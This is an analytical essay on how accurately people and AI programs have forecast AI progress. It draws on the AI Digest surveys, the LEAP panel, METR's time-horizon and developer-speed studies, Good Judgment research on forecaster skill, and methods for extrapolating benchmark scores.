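The two groups forecast differently but did about equally well because higher forecasts were an advantage on some benchmarks, such as Cybench, and a disadvantage on others, such as SWE-bench Verified. The dividing line between the groups also matched people's views of the coming year only loosely. As Epoch AI points out, someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think that human-level AI is decades away.

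The survey's median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030, and the consensus forecast on benchmarks was about right. From this, the AI Futures Project cautiously inferred that the world "naively" seemed roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030. The scores of the two groups weaken that inference, because if people who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks at least as well, the same accuracy could equally suggest that the world is on track for a later date.

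### The 2026 edition

The organisers are repeating the survey with forecasts for the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project announced the new survey on 17 January 2026, and it closed on 25 January. The first survey stayed open for more than seven weeks. If the second opened shortly before the announcement, its respondents had much more similar information than those in the first, so the date of a person's answer should matter less.

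Its questions again cover benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, along with how much AI helps people with their work. One is how quickly AI systems' time horizon is doubling. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR publishes the estimates. Traders can bet on the same question on the prediction-market site Manifold, where *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* shows a 53% chance that the answer will be below four months. The market provides a consensus from outside the survey, but a fair comparison would use its January price, since traders can react to news all year.

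When the questions resolve, the most informative test will be whether the same people do well again. All five named forecasters finished in the top tenth in 2025. If luck alone put them there and their results are independent, the chance that at least three will finish there again is below 1%. The true chance is higher, because three of them are colleagues who may share an outlook and so succeed or fail together.

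One person's second result will be much weaker evidence of skill, because Cotra could easily be a very good forecaster and still finish 80th. If people's scores in the two surveys have a correlation of 0.38, the earlier estimate for ten-question contests, someone who finished third in 2025 has only about a 36% chance of making the top tenth in 2026. With no skill, the chance is 10%.

It isn't yet clear who can take this test. The AI Futures Project said it would forecast again but didn't say which of its staff would enter. Neither it nor AI Digest has published a list of people who took part in both years. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on her blog in January but didn't say whether she had entered the survey. Her forecasts include a time horizon of 24 hours, combined revenue of $110bn and public concern of 2%, so anyone can compare them with the survey's medians on the matching questions.

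Most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, but her early results for 2026 suggest that she underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), which she wrote in August, she says that her time-horizon forecast already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also listed ten tasks that AI systems might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about 20%. She judged that progress on these tasks was running 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Lowering all of her 2026 forecasts to correct for the 2025 errors would have made the time-horizon forecast worse.

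This midyear check has the same bias towards fast progress as the XPT's Olympiad question, since no task can count as a failure until 31 December. Cotra also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she notes are disproportionately easy for AI systems. For the time-horizon forecast, she noted in January that METR would need new and longer tasks to measure 24 hours accurately. If METR can't measure the best systems by the end of the year, the survey's organisers will have to decide how to settle a question about them, and their decision could change the leaderboard order again.

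## Whether expecting faster progress explains the winners

Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low, and most other people's forecasts were lower still. When a crowd consistently underestimates progress, anyone who expects faster progress can beat its consensus forecast, so a winner's record could reflect skill or just a habit of forecasting high.

A forecaster who always predicts faster progress than the consensus should beat it only when it is too low. A skilled forecaster should be able to go above the consensus on some questions and below it on others. If the habit of predicting faster progress fully explains a forecaster's success, a crude rule such as adding 10% to every consensus forecast should do about as well.

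### Adding 10% to every forecast

A first test is to raise the median forecast by 10% on each of the seven numerical questions in the 2025 AI Digest survey. The outcomes below come from Epoch AI.

| | Median | Raised by 10% | Outcome | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 88 | 96.8 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| Cybench (%) | 62 | 68.2 | 82 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
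| OSWorld (%) | 60 | 66 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| FrontierMath (%) | 40 | 44 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Combined revenue ($bn) | 16 | 17.6 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Public concern (%) | 2 | 2.2 | 0.625 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The rule improves three forecasts (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue) and worsens the other four, and whether it helps overall depends on how errors are scored. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the average error hardly changes, from 10.1 points to 9.9. The average squared error falls by 18%, mostly because the Cybench forecast, which was the worst, improves.

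The result also depends on the size of the increase. Adding 3% instead of 10% would have improved five of the seven forecasts, because the RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians were slightly too low. But nobody could have known in January 2025 that 3% was the better choice.

Always forecasting higher than the consensus was therefore not a reliable way to beat this crowd, whose members already expected a lot from AI. Members who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate. The AI Futures Project's staff gained most on one question where the consensus was too low (Cybench) and one where it was too high (public concern), and always forecasting higher could not have produced both gains.

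### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's near-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panelists were more cautious. They answer five or six questions about once a month, and the institute plans to repeat some of them every year. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 per survey, according to Murphy and colleagues. Each question comes with background data and rules for settling it. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, which removes one unfair advantage that affected earlier contests.

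For most numerical questions, panelists give three numbers: a median, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure with a 75% chance. For the low and high figures, the penalty depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. Suppose someone's high figure for a benchmark is 20%. If the score turns out to be 33%, she loses 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 points. If it turns out to be 7%, she loses only 0.25 × 13 = 3.25, because she had said that the score would probably be below 20%. A cautious forecaster can therefore limit her losses by setting a high figure that allows for a surprise.

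Some of the panel's medians already look too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with later results. Several of the figures come from Benjamin Todd, who founded the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours and joined the panel in August 2025.

| | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
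| FrontierMath, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast shows how little skill it can take to beat a biased consensus. The best score is already at least 94%, so every expert who forecast more than the median of 75% will beat it. That could be nearly half of the experts, though only 23% expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

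The time-horizon forecasts come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. When it opened, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would require that length to double about every seven months, close to the long-run rate that METR reported in early 2025. On 8 May, METR added an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the progress the experts had expected over about eight months had therefore occurred before the survey closed.

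None of these questions has reached its deadline, and three of the four are about the best result achieved by a given date, which can only rise. As with the XPT's Olympiad question, early results can show that a forecast was too cautious but not that it was too optimistic, so an early list of the panel's errors will contain mostly underestimates.

One apparent underestimate may come from bad data. When panelists forecast how much work Americans would do with AI's help, the survey gave them a starting figure of 2% of working hours, taken from an early version of an academic paper. The later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. Todd says most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and the result was 5.7%. If all these figures measure the same thing, the forecasters expected the share to double, but it rose by about 40%. They would then have overestimated the growth and still forecast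 too low a share, because their starting figure was too low.

### Which LiveCodeBench Pro score is right?

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on competitive-programming problems of varying difficulty, and the panel forecast performance only on the hard ones. The panel's survey closed on 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% at that time on problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of the year, but he doesn't name the problem set.

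His 53% could be a score on easier problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 53% on medium problems and 0% on hard ones, although those results were for earlier models. His figure could also come from a different result on the hard set. A reader commenting on the institute's post said that GPT-5.2 solved five of the set's 15 problems, or 33%, and solving eight would give 53%. Since neither explanation is confirmed, 33% is the safer figure for judging the panel.

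With 15 problems, each one is worth 6.7 percentage points, and a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The question also counts the best score on any quarter's problems, so one easy set could permanently raise the outcome.

The panel's median was too low whether the score is taken as 33% or 53%, but the choice affects how forecasters who beat the median compare with each other. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026. With a score of 33%, his forecast is off by 10 points and a forecast of 50% is off by 17. With a score of 53%, his is off by 30 points and the 50% forecast is off by 3. A better model could still score above both figures before the question closes.

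### Does accuracy go with optimism?

If the institute published individual scores, readers could check whether the panelists who forecast high on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath also did well where the consensus was too high. The institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and look at what else they believe, but no such results appear to be public yet.

The panel's public sample provides some indirect evidence. Murphy and colleagues took the people in it who had accuracy scores from the institute's earlier studies and compared those scores with the same people's forecasts about AI. The correlations were all weak, no larger than 0.27 in either direction. People with better records tended to expect less progress in drug discovery, self-driving taxis and mathematics, but more investment in AI and more use of AI companions.

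So people with good forecasting records on other topics were not more optimistic about AI in general. If the biggest optimists end up at the top of the panel's rankings, their past accuracy may not have predicted it. But the people studied were members of the public, and the pattern could be different among experts or superforecasters.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But superforecasters predicted slightly longer time horizons than the experts did. They also expected AI systems to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

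He chose the questions and scored himself, so his comparison is weaker evidence than a contest with rules set in advance, though it does include his own mistakes. In March 2025 he published numbers for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. By his count, about three were on track and three or four were too low. He says that of five forecasts he later made for the panel, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

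| | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 33% or 53% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225bn | $100bn by July for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd beat the experts' median on LiveCodeBench Pro, and he thinks his time-horizon forecast is on track. Multiplying the experts' medians by 1.7 gives 23.8% and 5.8 hours, almost exactly what he forecast. Anyone could have matched him on these two questions by assuming that the experts were always too cautious by the same proportion, so his lead doesn't show that he understood either subject better.

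Revenue will be a better test, because he suspects his forecast was too high. If his figure and the superforecasters' $90bn cover the same companies, his will be closer only if the total exceeds $157.5bn. Not all his forecasts were high. Like most others, he expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and he says there have been none.

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% to rise by another two points, although low scores can keep doubling when progress is steady. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better. He may now be too high on revenue, which would suggest that he corrected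 too far.

His worst forecast was in mathematics. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000, by December 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm it, his Brier score on that question will be 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%. The median respondent to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers also thought such a solution was far off, and didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

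### Company leaders' predictions

Todd has a favourable view of company leaders' predictions, but he adjusts their timing. He says that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Many of the leaders' best-known predictions did not come true by the dates they gave.

In 2024, Elon Musk of xAI said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, rated Musk's prediction "mostly false" and Amodei's false. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rejects lines of code as a measure of how much code AI writes, so someone who counted lines might grade Amodei differently. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a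 website with no named author, also counts both predictions as misses, along with a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Only one of the five predictions it has resolved came true.

Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025, from company leaders and others. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. In the tenth, her own, she underestimated language models. The only prediction she graded as fully correct came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who said that no system would complete more than four tasks on a list of difficult ones by the end of the year.

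Taylor and Todd looked at different kinds of forecast, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Taylor used a convenience sample, and she points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year are more likely to expect impressive results. Todd mostly used the medians of large groups, which are rarely striking. Someone could be too optimistic by Taylor's standard and still beat the experts' median on every question in Todd's comparison.

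How well an optimist scores also depends on the deadline the organisers choose. One prediction on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. They didn't, so the prediction got a Brier score of 0.36. But if OpenAI's proof holds up, 60% would have been a much better answer to the question about 2027 than Todd's 7%.

Todd's adjustment has a similar weakness. Allowing up to three times as long would give Musk's claim several more years to come true. Todd also chose the adjustment after seeing the outcomes. To test it, someone would have to apply it now to open claims, such as Amodei's January 2025 statement, quoted in *Introducing LEAP*, that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

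### *AI 2027* as a public record

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for many of the events in its scenario, which makes it more specific than most public claims. When Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded it, they estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later in 2026, they raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecasts. At 75%, progress that takes nine months in the scenario takes a year in reality.

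The increase from 65% doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the two estimates are averages of different things. The later grading left out some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It also used a different method to grade AI's effect on the speed of AI research.

The averages also combine large errors in opposite directions. Todd notes that the scenario predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38bn a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn. But it also predicted that China's government would bring its AI companies together in a single project by mid-2026, and there was no sign that this had happened. The scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the poll its authors used. Two of them, Kokotajlo and Larsen, had gained points in the AI Digest survey only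 months before publishing the scenario by doing better than most on public concern, and the later error makes that success look less like lasting insight.

Comparing the scenario with other forecasts is harder, because no group of peers answered the same questions. Even if their forecasts could be put on the same scale, the result would depend on the true pace of progress. If it was 75% of the scenario's pace, a rival who expected anything between 50% and 100% was closer than the scenario. If it was 90%, the rival needed to expect between 80% and 100%. Someone who expected 60% would beat the scenario in the first case and lose to it in the second, and both 75% and 90% are within the authors' own range.

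A scenario is also a single story without probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score or a logarithmic score. Todd adds that the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Treating it as their median makes them look more over-optimistic than they were. But the difference between the two also lets them claim credit for events that happened on time and point to their slower median for those that didn't. Their answers to the AI Digest surveys, which other people also took, are a better record of their skill.

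### When the optimists were too high

Most of the optimists' wins involve benchmarks or revenue. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI, he calculated that AI systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

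For comparison, he estimated the latest models' time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Those estimates were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too long by the same standard.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the project, and an expert in that area could be up to ten times faster. As Naam says, this doesn't fully explain the gap. Dividing his ratios by ten still leaves ratios of about three and four.

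If task lengths keep doubling every four months, even a 33-fold gap would close in about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. But that period is short, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate at any given length.

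The forecasters had accepted some of this criticism before Naam made it. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a possible gap between benchmarks and real work, and that METR was trying to make its tests more realistic. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had also begun to give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers than to time horizons. They were unsure how long a time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without human programmers.

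METR's own tests settle questions about its time horizon, so Naam's argument doesn't change who wins them. But it does mean that a forecaster who was right about the benchmark could still give bad advice to a company deciding how much work to hand over to AI.

Experts have also been too optimistic about AI's effect on programming. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

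Raising these forecasts by 10% would have made all three less accurate, and a sceptic who expected no effect would have beaten every group. That sceptic would probably have done badly on FrontierMath. Someone who forecast low here and high on FrontierMath would have shown judgement that a fixed habit of forecasting high or low can't explain, but different people made the two sets of forecasts.

In early 2026, METR reported new data in which developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought both figures probably understated the time saved, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. Even so, 18% is less than half the saving the experts had predicted for the earlier tools.

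Kokotajlo treated the 4% figure as roughly a lower bound. In mid-2026 he estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. He relied partly on a survey in which Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times, which he discounted because he thought they were likely overestimating. The original trial is a reason to discount such estimates heavily, since its developers still believed after finishing their tasks that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

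## What better forecasters of AI do differently

A forecaster who correctly goes above the consensus on some questions and below it on others must be doing something better than her peers. Most research on what that might be comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast elections, wars and economic events. Some of its findings apply poorly to AI questions.

### Traits and habits

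Before each season of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues tested the volunteers' reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. During the tournament, they recorded how people worked. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy over the two years.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often people updated their forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
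| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning (visual puzzles) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Updating is associated with about 24% of the variation in accuracy, and open-mindedness with about 1% (the squares of their correlations with accuracy). The tests that people took beforehand together explain about 10%. Adding training and teamwork raises this to 20%, and adding updating and time spent raises it to 41%. These shares would be somewhat lower in a new group of people, because the researchers fitted them to this group's data.

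The table may understate how much reasoning ability matters, because the volunteers were already good at reasoning. They averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the puzzles, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. But the correlation between puzzle scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference in ability.

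The figure for updating is large mostly because frequent updaters were using more recent news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, how often people updated no longer predicted their accuracy, but the other measures still did.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found in *Small steps to accuracy* that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament made frequent, small changes, while less accurate ones tended to make rare, large changes or to repeat their first answer. According to Scientific American, people randomly assigned to an hour of training made smaller, more frequent updates and became more accurate. The random assignment is good evidence that the training improved accuracy, but the smaller updates may not have been the reason.

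### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that their one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of subjects (a correlation of about 0.87), compared with the 10% that Mellers and colleagues got from tests alone. A test this good could identify skilled forecasters without months of competition. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* had already found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical tournament.

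A test can explain as much as 75% of the variation in accuracy scores only if luck has little effect on them. If people differ in skill as much as the Good Judgment volunteers did, luck accounts for about 62% of the variation in a ten-question contest, so even a perfect test of skill could explain only 38%. Someone with an excellent test result could easily finish in the middle of the AI Digest leaderboard. The 75% figure also combines many subjects, so it doesn't show how well the test predicts accuracy on AI.

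Researchers can also measure skill without waiting for outcomes, by asking people to predict what other forecasters will say. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, describes this as almost as effective as scoring people against real results. The reasoning is that someone who can predict the consensus can produce a fairly accurate forecast of her own. But this method is poorly suited to finding people who beat the consensus. On Cybench, a respondent would have scored well by naming the median forecast of 62%, although the actual score was 82%.

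### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) investigates why some groups of Good Judgment forecasters were more accurate than others. Its BIN model divides the difference in accuracy into three parts. Bias is a steady tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the variation in a forecaster's predictions across questions that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the rest of that variation.

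They illustrate the idea with an example in which forecasters give the probability that a fair coin flipped twice lands heads both times. The Brier scores below follow from that example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the flips | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the first flip (information) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
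| Mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one (noise) | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.250 |

The forecaster who saw an unrelated flip changes her forecast as much as the one who saw the real flip, and her forecast is less accurate than that of someone with no information.

Real forecasters don't reveal what they have seen, so the researchers estimated bias, information and noise from many forecasts and outcomes. They assumed that an event happens if a hidden quantity is above zero, and that each forecaster sees an imperfect version of that quantity. Bias is the average gap between her version and the true quantity, information is how closely the two move together, and noise is the remaining variation in her version.

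The next table shows the model's results for forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Each figure is a percentage of the less accurate group's Brier score.

| Comparison | Gain from less noise | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
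| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. The project designed its training to reduce bias, but the training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suggest that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to unusually clever interpretations of the news.

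The model's noise term includes overconfidence, and the researchers acknowledge that it could also absorb systematic errors that the model doesn't describe. The table also doesn't separate the superforecasters' talent from the benefits of their elite teams.

Reducing noise helps a forecaster beat a typical peer much more than it helps her beat the group's average forecast, because averaging also reduces noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. A disciplined forecaster with ordinary information and the usual bias would therefore have little advantage over the average forecast of a large group.

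Most groups of forecasters in the Good Judgment data overestimated the probability of change, which occurred on only about 20% of the questions. Superforecasters had little of this bias. In the XPT, however, they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the specialists did. Scepticism about change may have made their political forecasts more accurate but their AI forecasts less accurate.

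### Mistakes in the AI Digest survey

A few dozen respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey chose to explain their forecasts in writing. Epoch AI read the explanations after the year ended and found several mistakes.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the trend in scores, and wrote that the benchmark was hard without quantifying the difficulty. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores might attract scrutiny, but the companies were less reluctant than these respondents assumed.

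Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which are probably impossible because 1.82 is the average of the estimated maximum scores for the benchmark's seven problems. They may have disagreed with those estimates, but Epoch AI suspects they never considered a maximum, although the survey's background notes contained the information needed to calculate it.

The RE-Bench forecasts also provide a little evidence that using past trends helps. People who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would work hard on this kind of task and that it suited the newest models. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their own forecast a naive guess. People in between relied more on past rates of improvement, and the outcome, 1.13, fell in their range. But they didn't all calculate the same rate, and this is only one question.

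The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error on revenue. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4bn gives $19.2bn, far below the actual $30.4bn. Misreading the question was probably a smaller problem. Of 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to revenue for the whole year.

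Epoch AI also noticed that some forecasters started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had already reported about 72% for o3. That may not have been a mistake, because o3's result didn't count towards the question.

The reaction to o3 on FrontierMath is harder to judge. The median forecast rose from about 11% before the announcement to about 51% after it, and the final score was 40.7%. Respondents overreacted, since a rise of about 30 points would have been right, but the median forecast's error still fell from about 30 points to about 10. Someone who followed the Good Judgment pattern of small steps and moved from 11% to 21% would have missed by about 20 points.

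Epoch AI's analysis describes a similar mistake by its writer. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to pass 50% by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he put too much weight on o3's result. He also says the difficulty levels are a poor guide to which problems AI systems can solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

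OpenAI had measured o3's score at roughly 25% in its own tests, but the highest score Epoch AI later measured for o3 was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's tests determined the answer to the survey question, so people who started from OpenAI's figure were starting several points too high.

### Choosing a scale

Forecasters who agree on the past scores and expect the trend to continue can still make very different forecasts. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 25% in six months. If the trend is a straight line, the score rises 15 points every six months and reaches 55% a year later.

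Another method uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so the odds tripled in six months. If they triple twice more in the next year, they reach 3 to 1, or 75%. Forecasters call this a steady rise in log-odds, because the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), increases by the same amount every six months.

| Months after the 25% score | Straight line | Steady log-odds |
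|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 50% |
| 12 | 55% | 75% |
| 18 | 70% | 90% |
| 24 | 85% | 96% |
| 36 | 115% | 99.6% |

A straight-line forecast eventually gives an impossible score, and it tends to be too low when scores are just starting to rise. Todd made this mistake when a score had risen from 2% to 4% and he expected it to gain another two points. Assuming a steady rise in log-odds would have given about 8%.

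The log-odds method suits a benchmark whose problems range smoothly from easy to hard, when AI systems improve at a steady rate. The systems can solve few problems at first, then many more in a short time, until only the hardest remain. If a benchmark has many easy problems and many very hard ones, with few in between, scores can stall halfway.

Log-odds and straight-line extrapolation are both unreliable after a sudden jump. About six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. Extending that rise for another six weeks would have given about 83% in log-odds or 46% in a straight line. Eleven months after that, the best score was still only 40.7%. A forecaster needs several results, preferably from the same tester, to estimate a rate of progress.

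Flawed test items can also keep scores below 100%. If a fifth of a benchmark's problems have wrong answers or faulty tests, an AI system may be unable to score above 80%, however good it is. A forecaster can allow for this by converting scores to shares of the achievable maximum before applying the log-odds method. In the example above, 10% and 25% become 12.5% and 31.25% of an 80% maximum. The forecast benchmark score for a year later then falls from 75% to 66%.

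A benchmark's maximum achievable score can be hard to know, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Some respondents forecast a score of about 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The actual score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems explained the shortfall, because other analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, and different models had together solved 87% of them.

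An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 makes flawed problems a more likely explanation. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI checked 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an AI system that failed them all could score at most about 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which may be how those models passed a few of the faulty tests.

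A benchmark can also change while a forecast is open. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a trend drawn through scores from before and after the update may partly reflect the changes to the tasks. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live web pages, which can change at any time.

### What researchers have tested on AI questions

The mistakes in the survey could plausibly explain bad forecasts, but the evidence for them is weaker than the Good Judgment correlations. Mellers and colleagues tested people before the tournament and then compared their test results with hundreds of forecasts. Epoch AI read a small, self-selected set of explanations after the answers were known, and it presents some of its conclusions as guesses.

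Accurate forecasters may have made many of the same mistakes. Someone who ignored the Cybench trend could still have forecast 80% because she expected rapid progress everywhere. In a better test, readers who don't know the outcomes would mark whether each explanation uses a trend, checks the starting figure and considers the maximum score. Researchers could then see whether forecasters who did these things were more accurate.

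The same caution applies to forecasters' accounts of their own errors, such as Cotra's explanation of her revenue forecast. Forecasters who were wrong can usually find a reason afterwards, and few examine their successes as closely.

The AI contests described so far compared accuracy with only a few characteristics of the forecasters. In the XPT, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. In the AI Digest survey, expecting human-level AI by 2030 made no clear difference to accuracy on benchmarks. Neither contest compared accuracy on AI questions with reasoning ability, open-mindedness or frequency of updating. Those traits may well help in forecasting AI, but the correlations in the first table come from forecasts of world politics.

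### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now perform competitively in general forecasting contests. Metaculus's FutureEval series compares AI forecasting programs with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the leading programs answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side and compared the two results using a score that works like a peer score between two entrants.

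The programs scored −1.25, which on a yes/no question means giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow lead could have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs had scored −20.03, equivalent to about 18% less probability.

The professionals had a clearer lead as individuals, with nine of the ten finishing above every program. Combining a few programs helped. The best program alone scored −4.51 against the professionals and groups of two to ten averaged around −2, but much larger groups did worse. As with the select crowds of human forecasters, a few good programs combined did better than all of them combined.

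Programs have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament where they compete with human forecasters. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that a program from Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Cup. While the summer Cup was still running, programs held five of the top ten places, including first. The newsletter's author works with Preseen, but he describes the Cup results as closer to an exhibition than a strict comparison. In the spring FutureEval contest, Preseen's highest-placed program came 11th, behind nine professionals and another program.

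The most disputed result comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute announced that it could not statistically distinguish several AI models from superforecasters. This is a weaker finding than showing that the two are equally good.

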